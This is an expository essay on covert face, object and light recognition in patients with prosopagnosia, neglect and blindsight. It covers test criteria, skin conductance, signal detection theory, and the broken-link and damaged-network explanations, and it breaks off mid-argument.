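# Covert knowledge in prosopagnosia, neglect and blindsight, and the criteria for implicit knowledge

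## Three disorders in which behaviour shows what the patient denies

Covert, or implicit, knowledge is information that measurably affects a person's behaviour or bodily responses although the person does not report having it. Knowledge that the person can report on request is overt, or explicit. Much of the argument about covert knowledge depends on evidence from three disorders that follow brain damage: prosopagnosia, in which people cannot recognise familiar faces; neglect, in which they fail to notice things on one side, usually the left; and blindsight, in which they respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

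In a typical case of prosopagnosia, a man who has had a stroke can describe the glasses and short grey hair in a photograph of his wife but doesn't recognise her, though he knows her at once when she speaks. In a typical case of neglect, a woman who has had a stroke copies a picture of a cottage between two trees. She draws only the right-hand tree and the right half of the cottage, and thinks the copy is finished. In a typical case of blindsight, a man with damage at the back of his brain says he sees none of the lights flashed on his blind side. When asked to guess where they are, he points to the right place far more often than he would by chance.

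The man with the photograph and the woman with the drawing show only their impairments in these scenes. A researcher can detect their covert knowledge by measuring something other than their answers, such as sweating or reaction time.

### Prosopagnosia

The German neurologist Bodamer coined the word "prosopagnosia" in 1947, though two ophthalmologists had described the loss of face recognition in 1867. Josephs and Josephs (2024), in *Prosopagnosia*, searched 23 years of records at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and found 336 patients with the complaint. Ten had the developmental form, present from birth or early childhood. The other 326 acquired it later. Of these, 235 had a degenerative disease such as Alzheimer's, and 91 had other causes, most often a stroke, epilepsy or a tumour. For 96 of the 326, the diagnosis rested on the complaint of the patient or a relative, with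 no test to confirm it, so the proportions are rough. The anatomy is better established. Focal lesions were most often in the right temporal and right occipital lobes, and neurologists trace the disorder mainly to the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that links the two lobes. Damage on the right side alone can be enough to cause it.

Neurologists also distinguish two types of prosopagnosia. In the apperceptive type, the patient sees features such as a beard or a mole but cannot combine them into a particular person's face. The damage tends to lie towards the back of the region. In the associative type, the patient can match two pictures of the same face, so perception seems to work, but the patient recalls nothing about the person from the face. The damage tends to lie further forward, in the anterior temporal lobe.

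Patients with prosopagnosia keep their knowledge of people and can reach it by any route other than the face. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia*, tested a British man whom they call Herschel, who had two strokes in 2008. Four days after Charles III became king, Herschel looked at six photographs of him, one at a time, and recognised none, though in the same session he recognised five out of six photographs of Margaret Thatcher. Given written names some weeks later, he supplied biographical details for every famous person in the study. His recognition of everyday objects is normal, even of objects that look much alike. His severe but patchy loss of face recognition matters later, because some explanations of covert knowledge assume that the damaged system still functions a little.

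A face-naming test alone is a poor way to establish the loss, because many people recognise a face but cannot find the name. Examiners at the Mayo Clinic therefore gave credit for any correct information about a famous face. In a more formal version, the patient saw ten panels of three faces and pointed to the famous one in each; eight or fewer correct counted as abnormal. Josephs and Josephs excluded 13 people whose only trouble was with names. Research groups usually add a test of memory for newly learned faces and require a score at least two standard deviations below the healthy average, a level that roughly one healthy person in forty would fall below. They also test vision, memory, attention and language, as in *Scanning faces*, to rule out a more general deficit.

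Who counts as a case of prosopagnosia depends heavily on the test. *Face Identity Tests and Inclusion Criteria in Self-Identified Acquired Prosopagnosia* covers a small sample of people who described themselves as having acquired prosopagnosia. Of these, 82% scored more than two standard deviations below the mean on famous faces, 55% on a standard test of memory for new faces, and only 18% on a test of face perception.

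### Neglect, and two conditions that resemble it

Li and Malhotra (2015), in *Spatial neglect*, define neglect as an inability to perceive, report and turn towards events on the side of space opposite the brain damage. Patients may also have some sensory loss, but it does not account for the neglect. People with severe left-sided neglect eat only the food on the right half of the plate and shave only the right half of the face. The usual cause is a large right-hemisphere stroke in the territory of the middle cerebral artery. Most such strokes damage temporal or frontal areas as well as the parietal lobe, which textbooks associate with neglect, and injury to the fibre tracts between these areas can be enough to cause it. Estimates of how often neglect follows a right-hemisphere stroke range from 43% in *Paper to Pixels* to 82%, the highest figure that Li and Malhotra cite, partly because research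 groups use different tests.

Neglect is a disorder of attention, and the patient's eyes may work well. Some patients show neglect even when asked to describe a familiar place from memory, such as the main square of their home town, leaving out the landmarks on the left of the remembered scene.

Clinicians mostly test for neglect with pencil and paper. In a cancellation task the patient gets a sheet covered with small items and marks all those of one kind. *The neuroanatomy of visual extinction following right hemisphere brain damage* describes versions with 35 bells among other shapes and 60 letter As among other letters. People with neglect begin at the right-hand edge, and in severe cases they never reach the left, even with unlimited time. In a copying task they omit the left side of each object. Asked to mark the middle of a line, they put the mark too far to the right. A patient may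 fail one of these tests and pass another, and may do better in the morning than in the afternoon, so clinicians prefer to give several. In *Predicting individual long-term prognosis of spatial neglect*, one abnormal result out of three tests was enough for the diagnosis. That rule catches mild cases, but it also gives rather different patients the same diagnosis.

Hemianopia, which is blindness in the same half of the visual field in both eyes, is easy to mistake for neglect. It follows damage to the visual pathway behind the point where the optic nerves meet, and the blind region stops at or near the vertical midline. Neglect has no such border and weakens gradually from left to right, so a patient can miss the left-hand object of a pair even when both are in the right half of the field. Many patients have both conditions, and Li and Malhotra warn that severe neglect can make hemianopia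 very hard to detect.

Extinction is the failure to notice an item on the affected side only when another item appears on the good side at the same time. In the bedside test, the examiner wiggles a finger on the patient's left, then one on the right, then both together. The patient reports each finger when it moves alone, but only the right one when both move. According to *Visuospatial Neglect*, extinction occurs in 24% of patients with right-hemisphere lesions. It often accompanies neglect and sometimes outlasts it, but a patient with neglect can miss an item on the left even when no other item is present.

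Extinction is a better case than hemianopia for studying covert knowledge. If a patient with hemianopia shows no sign of having processed a picture on the left, the picture may never have reached the cortex that would have processed it. A patient with extinction denies seeing an item that they have just reported when it appeared alone, so blindness on that side cannot explain the denial.

### Blindsight

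Blindsight arises after damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signal from the eyes. Damage on one side leaves patients blind in the opposite half of the visual field (hemianopia), but some can still detect, locate or tell apart things there. Pöppel, Held and Frost showed in 1973 that such patients could locate lights they said they could not see, and a year later Weiskrantz and colleagues found that their patient DB could point to them accurately. When made to guess, some patients could also tell X from O or horizontal from vertical lines and, in some conditions, name the direction of movement almost without error.

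Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, distinguish two forms of blindsight. In type I, the patient performs well but reports no awareness of any kind. In type II, the patient reports a feeling that something happened but insists that it was not like seeing.

Most researchers explain blindsight by smaller visual routes that bypass the primary visual cortex. One runs through the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that helps to direct the eyes. Another runs from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station between eye and cortex, straight to an area specialised for motion. Derrien and colleagues report a study of 17 patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, in which all those with blindsight had kept this second connection. Alternatively, small islands of the primary visual cortex may have survived. For this reason, Phillips, in *Blindsight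 Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, treats careful mapping of the lesion as essential. He notes that nobody has carefully mapped DB's lesion, because he has metal clips in his brain.

Clinicians establish the blindness by perimetry, which maps the visual field. The patient fixes his gaze on a central point while a machine flashes small spots of light at different places and strengths, and he presses a button whenever he sees one. Sungkarat, Chaeyklinthes and colleagues (2024), in *Preserved motion perception and the density of cortical projections to V5*, used a standard instrument with flashes of a fifth of a second, on which a person with complete hemianopia scores about 50% of a full field. They point out that the test could not reveal blindsight, because patients were told to press only when they saw something. They also note that it reached only 24 degrees from the centre,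 and vision may survive beyond that. Some patients consciously see moving things, though not still ones, in a region that the machine marks as blind. Sungkarat and colleagues argue that this ability, the Riddoch phenomenon, differs from blindsight and that recent studies have confused the two.

### Direct tests, indirect tests and forced choice

In a direct test, the examiner asks the patient for the information itself, such as whose face this is or whether there was a light. In an indirect test, the patient does some other task, and the information shows in his speed or accuracy, or in a bodily response. *Measuring unconscious cognition* sets out the usual argument for unconscious processing, which requires a score of zero on the direct test and a score above zero on the indirect one. The weak point of this argument is the inference that a patient who scores zero on the direct test has no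 awareness of the information.

Much indirect evidence comes from priming, in which an earlier or accompanying item changes the response to another item. A researcher might ask a prosopagnosic patient to sort printed names into politicians and pop stars. Pitcher and colleagues describe experiments from the 1980s in which a face shown before or beside the name altered the patient's sorting time, although the patient recognised none of the faces. Other patients learned true pairings of faces and names faster than false ones.

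In a forced-choice test, the person must pick one of the options on offer, even if it feels like a guess. This is a direct test because the question concerns the stimulus itself, although the examiner does not ask whether the patient saw anything. The evidence for covert face recognition and for unnoticed objects in neglect comes mainly from indirect tests. In blindsight, the patient answers a direct question about the stimulus well ("which of these two was it?") but denies having seen the stimulus when asked ("did you see it?"). *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how Weiskrantz recorded both answers. After each forced choice, the patient pressed one of a set of "commentary keys" to indicate whether he had seen the stimulus.

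### What a skin conductance response can indicate

A skin conductance response is a brief rise in how well the skin carries electricity. Sweat glands in the palms and soles cause it, and only the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls them. Researchers record the response by passing a very weak current between two electrodes on the skin. It follows surprising or novel events and is larger when the event is more significant or arousing to the person. In prosopagnosia, Bauer and then Tranel and Damasio used it to look for signs of recognition in patients who could not consciously recognise the faces they saw.

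If familiar faces produce larger skin conductance responses than unfamiliar ones, and the two sets do not differ in some other way that would catch attention, then something in the patient's nervous system has distinguished the familiar from the unfamiliar. The measure supports little beyond that. Skin conductance rises equally for pleasant and unpleasant things, so it cannot show whether a face is loved or feared, and a larger response does not identify the person. *Empathy development from adolescence to adulthood* cautions that skin conductance is not in itself an emotional response. Because even healthy people show no response on some trials, a flat reading on one trial is weak evidence that the patient's nervous system did not register the face.

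In Phillips and Block, *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips argues that responses such as sweating belong to the autonomic nervous system and are not exercises of the person's own agency. If he is right, a sweating palm shows that the body has registered a face, but not whether the patient perceives it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A patient's "yes" or "no" depends both on what the patient can detect and on how ready they are to say yes. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, provides a separate measure of each.

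A detection experiment might have 200 trials, with a faint light on 100 of them and nothing on the other 100. After each trial the examiner asks whether there was a light. Saying "yes" when there was a light is a hit, and saying "yes" when there was none is a false alarm. Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces some internal signal, since the nervous system is never perfectly quiet. A light raises the signal on average, but the signal varies from trial to trial, so it can be stronger on some blank trials than on some trials with a light. The observer says yes whenever the signal passes a certain cut-off.

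Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average signal on light trials and the average on blank trials, in units of how much the signal varies. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers calculate both from the answers:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here "hits" means the proportion of light trials on which the person said yes, and "false alarms" means the same for blank trials. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% about +1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2.

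An observer who says yes to 69% of the lights and 31% of the blanks has z values of about +0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1 and c is 0. A more cautious observer who says yes to 16% of the lights and 2% of the blanks has z values of about −1 and −2, so d′ is again 1, but c is 1.5. A positive c means a bias towards saying "no", called a conservative criterion. The two observers distinguish lights from blanks equally well, but anyone who counted only the hits would think the cautious one was nearly blind.

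Forced choice avoids this problem. The light appears in one of two intervals, and the observer is asked which. The observer picks the interval with the stronger signal, so the cut-off no longer matters. With a d′ of 1, the theory predicts about 76 correct choices in 100, for the cautious observer as much as for the other. Forced choice also helps where the formulas break down. If someone answers "no" on every trial, there are no hits or false alarms, and d′ can't be calculated because z has no finite value at zero. Researchers can add half a response to each empty cell, as in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, but the resulting figure depends more on this correction than on the patient's answers.

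A conservative criterion can come from low confidence, low mood or a fixed belief about one's own abilities. Phillips adds that people with new damage may keep using a cut-off that suited their old eyesight. Because d′ applies to any task that separates two kinds of trial, researchers can also use it to compare a direct and an indirect test on one scale. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* argues for this comparison because there is a gap to explain only if the indirect test is actually more sensitive than the direct one.

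### What "aware" can mean

A clinical note that a patient was "unaware" of a face or a light can mean that he had no conscious experience of it, that he could not use the information in reasoning, choosing or acting, or that he did not report it. In everyday seeing these go together, so one word covers all three.

A blindsight patient who points correctly when pressed to guess has made limited use of visual information without reporting any sight. Derrien and colleagues describe the opposite pattern. About half of one group of hemianopic patients, given a scale that included "I felt something" as well as "I saw something", could reliably report that something had appeared, but their forced choices stayed at chance. The finding is still disputed, and it also suggests that a patient's denial depends on the words the examiner offers.

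Experimenters can observe what patients report and how they use information, but they have to infer what patients experience, which is where the disagreement starts. Block concedes that there is no scientific proof that any particular state is unconscious, but adds that the same is true of conscious states, and that we can have good reasons without proof. Phillips replies that when someone fails to report a stimulus, it is always possible that they perceived it consciously but had a conservative criterion for reporting it. Block finds brain-damaged patients less convincing than healthy volunteers as evidence for unconscious perception, because damage makes their answers harder to interpret.

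Researchers have proposed four explanations of the gap between what these patients do and what they report. One group, whose case Pitcher and colleagues summarise, holds that the knowledge is intact but disconnected from the processes that produce awareness. Others think that the knowledge itself is damaged, and that what remains can speed a response or cause sweating but is too little for awareness. On a third view, close to the thinking behind Weiskrantz's commentary keys, perceiving and judging that one perceives are separate abilities, so an injury can remove the judgement and spare the perception. Phillips argues that blindsight patients do see, very faintly and strangely, but say that they see nothing because their criterion for reporting sight is so conservative.

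## First view: the knowledge is intact and cut off from awareness

On the first view, when a man with prosopagnosia looks at his wife, his brain still matches her face to the right stored record, as it did before his stroke. This match can speed up his responses or make him sweat, but it never reaches whatever lets him say or feel that he knows her.

This view holds that recognition still works normally and that the fault lies between recognition and awareness. The original experiments with faces mostly test whether recognition still works. The location of the fault is inferred from a comparison of many kinds of brain damage.

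### Sweating at the right name

In *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, Bauer (1984) borrowed the guilty knowledge test from lie detection. In this test, an examiner reads out several possible details of a crime, only one of them true, and records the suspect's bodily responses. An innocent suspect has no reason to react more to the true detail than to the others. Bauer showed a prosopagnosic patient photographs of famous people and of the patient's family. For each face, he read out five names, one of them correct, and recorded the patient's skin conductance.

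The patient identified none of the faces unprompted. When he had to choose from five names, he did no better than chance, or one right answer in five. His skin responses separated the correct names from the wrong ones far more accurately.

This design reveals more than comparing familiar with unfamiliar faces, where a larger response may mean only that the face has been seen before. Here the patient's body had to respond more to the correct name than to four others. Unless that name was more striking in itself, his brain must have connected it with the face in the photograph.

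In *Knowledge without awareness*, Tranel and Damasio (1985) report that two patients produced frequent, large skin conductance responses to the faces of people they had once known but could no longer recognise, and no such responses to strangers' faces. The result held in a later test of four patients, none of whom could separate familiar from unfamiliar faces when asked to rate them. Tranel and Damasio's *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* describes the opposite pattern in four patients with frontal damage, who recognised familiar faces normally but whose skin responses did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces.

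These researchers drew a more cautious conclusion than the first view requires. Tranel and Damasio inferred that an early step of recognition survives, which can happen even when later steps fail. Bauer's explanation involved several connections between the visual areas and the limbic system, a set of structures concerned with emotion, so the sweating could have depended on a different route from ordinary recognition.

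### What patient PH could do with faces he did not know

Evidence from reaction times and learning, mostly in one man, persuaded many psychologists. In 1987, De Haan, Young and Newcombe reported experiments with PH, who had been unable to recognise any face since a closed head injury about four years earlier, though he knew people by their names. When he saw one famous face and one unknown face and had to choose the familiar one, he scored at chance.

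PH then did tasks that did not depend on knowing who anyone was. In the matching task, he saw two photographs at once and judged whether they showed the same person. This requires only comparing the pictures, so in principle familiarity should not help. Yet PH, like the healthy volunteers, answered faster when the faces were famous. He showed this advantage only when he had to match internal features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

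In the interference task PH sorted printed names, and a face from the wrong category slowed him down. Politicians and pop stars, for instance, tend to look different, so the faces could have interfered without PH recognising anybody. The researchers therefore matched the faces in each category for physical appearance, and the interference remained. PH's brain had evidently derived something like the person's occupation from the face.

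The learning task required still more specific information. PH had to memorise a name or an occupation for each photograph in a series, and he learned the true pairings better than the false ones. If the injury had destroyed his knowledge of whose face was whose, the two sets should have been equally hard. PH also showed covert recognition of people he had met only since his accident. His brain was therefore still storing new faces, which is hard to explain if the injury had left only remnants of his memory for old ones.

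Faces also primed names, a finding that Bobes et al. (2004) credit to Young, Hellawell and De Haan (1988). In an example from this series of studies, described in Schacter's *Implicit knowledge* (1992), a photograph of Prince Charles sped up a patient's response to the name Princess Diana, even though he did not recognise the photograph. Charles's face contains no clue to Diana's name, so the faster response must have come through stored knowledge about the two of them.

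A conservative criterion cannot easily explain these denials, because PH and Bauer's patient also failed forced-choice tests, which the criterion does not affect. On this point the evidence from faces is stronger than the evidence from blindsight, where patients do well on forced-choice tests.

The claim that recognition runs *normally* is less secure. PH performed comparably to healthy people on the indirect tasks, but he is a single case. Pitcher (2023), looking back on the reports of the 1980s, attributes covert recognition to some prosopagnosic patients, and Schacter mentions a case in which Young and his colleagues looked for it and found none. Schacter also observes that patients with prosopagnosia or blindsight usually do worse than healthy people on the indirect tests too. In those cases, the first view has to explain why a system that works normally produces a reduced output.

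### The same gap in other disorders

Schacter, McAndrews and Moscovitch (1988), in *Access to consciousness*, argued that patients with many different disorders show the same pattern. They do very badly on a direct test of the damaged ability but well on an indirect one, in some cases as well as healthy people. The range of disorders matters because a fault in face recognition alone would tell us little about awareness.

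Their most thoroughly studied example was amnesia. An amnesic patient reads a list of words and a few minutes later denies having seen any list. The examiner then shows the patient three letters, such as TAB, and asks for the first word that comes to mind. The patient answers TABLE, a word from the list, more often than someone who never saw the list, and about as often as a healthy person who had read it. Some amnesic patients learned over months to operate and program a small computer, though at the start of a session they could not remember having used one.

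Other cases involved language. People with alexia, who can read only by spelling a word out letter by letter, saw words too briefly to spell them out. They said they could not identify the words, but they could tell better than chance whether a string of letters was a real word and what category its meaning belonged to. Some patients with aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) failed comprehension tests, yet a word they had failed to understand still primed a related one. The survey also covered blindsight, neglect and patients with surgically separated cerebral hemispheres.

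### Schacter's model and the argument for a broken link

*Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (Schacter, 1990) describes DICE ("Dissociable Interactions and Conscious Experience"), a model that Schacter had published the year before to explain this pattern. In the model, each knowledge module handles one kind of information, such as words, concepts or spatial layout, and a separate memory stores recent events with their times and places. The modules and the event memory all feed into one conscious awareness system, and a person becomes aware of a particular thing only when a module or the event memory activates that system. The awareness system feeds an executive system, which starts voluntary actions.

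Covert knowledge is possible because a module can also act directly on speech and movement, without going through the awareness system. When the word TABLE activates its entry in the module for words, the entry stays easier to activate for a time, so the person completes TAB as TABLE. Skills such as riding a bicycle are stored in a separate habit system that has no connection to awareness, so nobody, injured or healthy, can inspect them.

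Schacter reasoned that a break in the link between the face module and the awareness system would explain why a prosopagnosic patient loses awareness only of faces, while the module still affects behaviour through its other outputs. Damage to the awareness system itself should remove awareness in every domain, because everything passes through it. But amnesic patients read words without difficulty, alexic patients recognise faces, and prosopagnosic patients remember what they had for breakfast. Destroying the face module would limit the loss to faces, but the module could then no longer produce priming or interference.

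The argument works by elimination, so it is sound only if it covers every possible explanation. Its only options are that a module works or is destroyed, but a partly damaged module might still produce enough output for priming and too little for awareness. Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) built a rival explanation on that possibility in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*.

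Schacter himself raised a different difficulty. The indirect and direct tests may draw on different stores, and the injury may have destroyed only the one the direct test uses. In that case nothing is disconnected, and the patient lacks the information that conscious recollection needs.

He illustrated this with an experiment on amnesic patients that he had run with McAndrews and Glisky. The patients read puzzling sentences such as "The notes were sour because the seams split" and tried to think of a word that would make sense of them (here, "bagpipe"). If they failed, the experimenter told them the word. At delays of up to a week, even severely amnesic patients solved more of the sentences the second time than the first, though they did not recognise them. The first session may only have altered the patients' general knowledge of words, and their memory of the event, with its time and place,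 could be gone rather than intact and out of reach.

Work with healthy volunteers made the two-store explanation more plausible. Schacter, Cooper and Delaney had people study drawings of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects. One group judged whether each object faced left or right, which made them attend to its overall shape. The other group thought of a real object that it resembled. Both groups later saw studied and new drawings for a tenth of a second each and decided whether each object could exist as a solid. The group that had judged direction was right about 78% of the possible objects they had studied and 66% of the new ones, a clear priming effect. The other group scored 76% and 73%, which was not a reliable difference.

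Conscious recognition showed the opposite pattern. The group that had judged direction called 69% of the old objects and 26% of the new ones old, while the other group's figures were 88% and 19%. Sensitivity (d′) was roughly 1.1 in the first group and 2.1 in the second. So the study task that nearly doubled sensitivity in conscious recognition removed the priming, which would be odd if priming and recognition drew on a single record of the object.

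Schacter concluded that to prove a disconnection in amnesia, researchers would need indirect evidence of the information that conscious recollection uses, namely where and when the event took place. He knew of no such evidence. Prosopagnosia seemed to him the best case for a disconnection, and PH's results suggest why. Indirect tests showed that PH's brain still had information about whether a face was familiar and about the person's occupation and name, none of which he could report.

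By 1992 Schacter was more doubtful about the model in general. He pointed out that it implies a "consciousness module", for which there was little experimental evidence. The neuroscientist Edelman had proposed a theory that kept a shared explanation for the disorders without the module. It held that each kind of awareness depends on loops of connections between brain regions, and that an injury can interrupt some loops and spare others. That theory had no direct experimental support. Schacter thought that amnesia, in which performance on indirect tests is fully normal, probably needed a different explanation from prosopagnosia and blindsight, in which it usually is not.

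### A working model of the broken link

Schacter's diagram does not specify how much activation passes along a link or how much is enough. Burton, Bruce and Johnston (1990), in *Understanding face recognition with an interactive activation model*, had already turned an earlier diagram of face recognition by Bruce and Young into a program that specifies both. Burton, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding covert recognition*, used the program to imitate PH.

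The program consists of simple units joined by links. Each known face has a face unit, each known name has a name unit, and each person has a person unit linked to both. Semantic units stand for facts such as "royal" or "politician", and each is linked to the person units of everyone the fact applies to. Linked units of different kinds excite each other. Units of the same kind inhibit each other, so as one becomes more active, the rest become less active. A face counts as familiar when the activation of its person unit passes a threshold.

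In a healthy system, Charles's face primes recognition of Diana's name. His face unit excites his person unit, which excites the semantic unit for royalty, which sends some activation on to Diana's person unit. Her unit stays below the threshold, so the program does not class her as present. But if her name appears next, her unit is already partly active and passes the threshold sooner.

The model simulates prosopagnosia by weakening the links between the face units and the person units while leaving all the units intact. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that each unit keeps 80% of its activation from one step to the next and adds whatever its links bring in, and that the threshold for familiarity is 0.4. In the healthy system, Charles's face adds 0.1 to his person unit at each step. The unit climbs towards 0.5, the level at which it loses as much as it gains, and passes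 the threshold on the eighth step. After the damage, the face adds only 0.06 at each step and the unit levels off at 0.3, so the program never classes the face as familiar, however long it stays in view.

Activation of 0.3 is still enough to affect units further on. Suppose some of it travels through "royal" and leaves Diana's person unit at 0.06. Her name then adds the usual 0.1 a step, and her unit passes the threshold on the seventh step instead of the eighth, as it would have without the unrecognised face. Interference works in a similar way. A politician's face weakly excites the "politician" unit, which competes with "entertainer" and delays the decision about an entertainer's name.

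Burton and colleagues report that this one change reproduced PH's results for priming and interference, and they call their explanation the most natural and economical one. They also apply the model to two other patients. MS had prosopagnosia without covert recognition, which the model would reproduce if the face units themselves were damaged. ME could tell that a person was familiar but could not recall facts about them, as if the links between person units and semantic units had failed. *Simulating face recognition* (Young and Burton, 1999) compares the model with Farah's network, which has no separate unit for each person.

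The program supports the first view only in part. It keeps the stored knowledge intact and puts the damage in a connection, as the view requires. But it has a threshold instead of an awareness system, and the damaged link is the only route from a face to any knowledge about the person. If the link broke completely, priming would disappear along with recognition. In Schacter's model, the link can break completely because covert effects have a separate outlet. Burton and colleagues have to let some signal through, so the knowledge in their model is only partly cut off.

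If the link is only weak, enough extra activation should push a person unit over the threshold. Showing several members of one family together might do this, since their person units excite one another through the facts they share. If the link to awareness is severed, no amount of such help would restore recognition.

### The global workspace

Schacter credited the separation of awareness from specialised processing to several earlier writers, among them the psychologist Bernard Baars, who developed it into global workspace theory in the 1980s. Baars observed that the brain does many things at once without our noticing, while we can be aware of very little at a time. He proposed that specialised processors work in parallel, each on its own material, and compete for entry to a small shared store. Whatever enters the store becomes available to all the processors, including those that control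 speech, planning, memory and deliberate action. On this theory, to be conscious of something is to have it available in this way.

The first view is easy to state in these terms. In PH the processor for faces still identifies the person, and the result still affects neighbouring processors, which is why a face can speed up a name. But the result does not enter the workspace, so PH cannot mention it, reason from it or decide to act on it. The theory also avoids a difficulty that troubled Schacter, because the workspace need not be a module in one place. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have identified it with a network of neurons whose long fibres connect the frontal and parietal lobes with the rest of the cortex.

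In 2006 Dehaene and colleagues distinguished two ways a stimulus can fail to enter the workspace, which they called subliminal and preconscious processing. In subliminal processing, the stimulus is too weak, like a word flashed for a few hundredths of a second between two patterns. Such a word can cause some priming, but looking harder for it will not bring it into awareness. In preconscious processing, the stimulus is strong enough but the person's attention is elsewhere, as when someone absorbed in a book misses a remark made in an ordinary voice. It is called preconscious because the stimulus would become conscious if attention turned to it in time.

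The distinction separates the three disorders, which Schacter's single diagram does not. Extinction resembles the missed remark. The signal from the left can be strong enough to reach awareness, and it fails to do so only when something on the right draws attention away. It therefore makes sense to describe the information as intact but kept out of awareness. In blindsight, the signal carried by the smaller visual routes may never be strong enough, wherever the patient directs his attention.

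Prosopagnosia is harder to classify. PH was attending to the faces, often because the experimenter had asked him a question about them, so inattention cannot explain why he was unaware of whose they were. Either the signal from the face was too weak to enter the workspace, or it was strong but had no connection to it. Only the latter fits the first view as its defenders state it.

Ellis, Young and Koenken (1993) recorded skin conductance in people without prosopagnosia while showing them familiar and unfamiliar faces. Some faces were shown for long enough to recognise, and others for a time measured as too short for that person to recognise a face. Familiar faces produced larger responses at both durations. Like the patients, these volunteers responded more to familiar faces even when they could not recognise them, though only the brief display prevented recognition. Skin conductance therefore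 cannot show whether a patient's face recognition is intact but cut off from awareness or is itself impaired.

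## Second view: the knowledge is damaged, and awareness needs more of it than behaviour does

The volunteers who sweated at briefly shown faces failed to recognise them because their brains had received too little of each face, not because a link was broken. The second view explains prosopagnosia in a similar way. The patient's face recognition system still works, but so poorly that its output is seldom enough to produce a name or a feeling of familiarity, though it can still speed a response or help the patient learn. Farah and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to the idea that the system is intact but has lost its access to consciousness.

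Both views accept that PH's brain had information about the faces he failed to recognise. On the first view it had as much as before the accident, and on the second only a fraction. If the second view is right, there is no need to suppose a separate awareness system. One damaged system would then explain both why he couldn't name a face and why it slowed his responses, and the two tests would differ only in how much information they need from that system.

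### The network

To find out whether a damaged system would behave like this, Farah and colleagues trained a small artificial network to recognise people and then removed parts of it. Three of its five groups of units represent the face as seen, facts about the person (the semantic units) and the name. The other two consist of hidden units, one group between the face and semantic units and the other between the semantic and name units. The hidden units have no preset meaning, and training gives them whatever role helps the network get from a face to the facts and from the facts to a name. The links run in both directions, so a name can also call up a face.

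In the program that Burton and colleagues used to simulate PH, one unit stands for Charles's face and another for Charles himself. In this network, each person is a pattern of activity across a group of units, and every unit takes part in the patterns of many people. Modellers call this a distributed representation. The network stores its knowledge of people in the strengths, or weights, of the links between units, not in a list.

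Training sets these weights. The network receives one of a person's three patterns, such as the face, and has to produce the other two. The training rule compares two runs. In one run the network settles on its own answer, and in the other the trainer holds the correct answer in place. Each weight then changes by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × (joint activity with the answer supplied − joint activity without it)

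Joint activity is the product of two linked units' activities. Suppose a hidden unit is at 0.8 in both runs, while a name unit is at 0.9 with the answer supplied and at 0.4 without it. The products are 0.72 and 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.1, the link grows by 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.32) = 0.04, and next time the name unit will be slightly more active. After many such corrections, spread over all the links, the network can produce the right facts and name for any face it has learned.

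Farah and colleagues then removed units from the visual part of the network, which handles faces, and left the semantic and name units alone. The damaged network recognised faces badly, but it showed covert recognition in three quite different tasks.

### What the damaged network could still do

In the first task, relearning, the damaged network learned its old pairs of faces and names faster than new pairings, just as PH learned true pairs better than false ones.

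A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the damaged network answers with whichever name receives the strongest input. One face now sends 0.40 to the right name and 0.45 to a wrong name that shares some units with the right one, so the network answers wrongly. Suppose also that each round of training adds 0.05 to the name being taught and takes 0.05 from each of its rivals. After one round, the right name has 0.45 and its rival 0.40, and the network answers correctly. If the trainer instead teaches a false name that starts from zero, it takes five rounds to overtake the others. The remaining knowledge was too weak to produce the right answer before training, but it reduced the training needed from five rounds to one.

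The second task concerned speed. When the network is shown a face, its units keep adjusting their activity in response to one another until the pattern stops changing. Training makes the units that represent a known face support one another, so the network settles quickly on that face. Damage removes some of this support, but the remaining units still support one another more for a familiar face than for an unfamiliar one, so the damaged network settled faster on familiar faces. Farah and colleagues take this as the counterpart of PH's faster matching of famous faces.

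In the third task, the network made a decision about a name while a face was present. A face that the network could no longer identify still affected the decision, as in PH's interference task. The damaged face units still pushed the semantic units weakly towards the right occupation. Because the name was pushing the same units, even a weak push from the face changed how long they took to settle.

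The modellers added nothing to produce covert recognition in any of these tasks. They trained the network only to recognise people, and the gap between the two kinds of test appeared when they damaged it, which is why they call the gap an emergent property.

### Why naming can fail so completely

A damaged system can still hold some information about faces and yet name almost none of them, because a name is correct only if all its parts are. Suppose a name is a pattern across ten on/off units, and damage leaves each unit with an independent 70% chance of being in the correct state. All ten will be correct in fewer than 3 trials out of 100. On average, though, seven of the ten units will match the right name, compared with five for an unrelated name, and an indirect test can detect that difference.

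A forced-choice test can do this too, which is a difficulty for the second view. Someone choosing between two names need only pick the closer match. In the example, that would give the right answer about four times out of five. But PH and Bauer's patient both scored at chance on such tests.

Defenders of the second view can answer that these patients have much less information left than the example assumes. If each unit is correct 55% of the time, the closer match is the right name in about 59 choices out of 100. On a test of 20 such choices, the usual standard for beating chance is a score of 15 or more, which a person with that success rate would reach only about one time in nine. A short forced-choice test can therefore easily miss a weak signal. Reaction-time tests usually have many trials, and each trial gives a measurement in milliseconds rather than just a right or wrong answer.

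This answer has a price, because a signal that weak should also produce small indirect effects.

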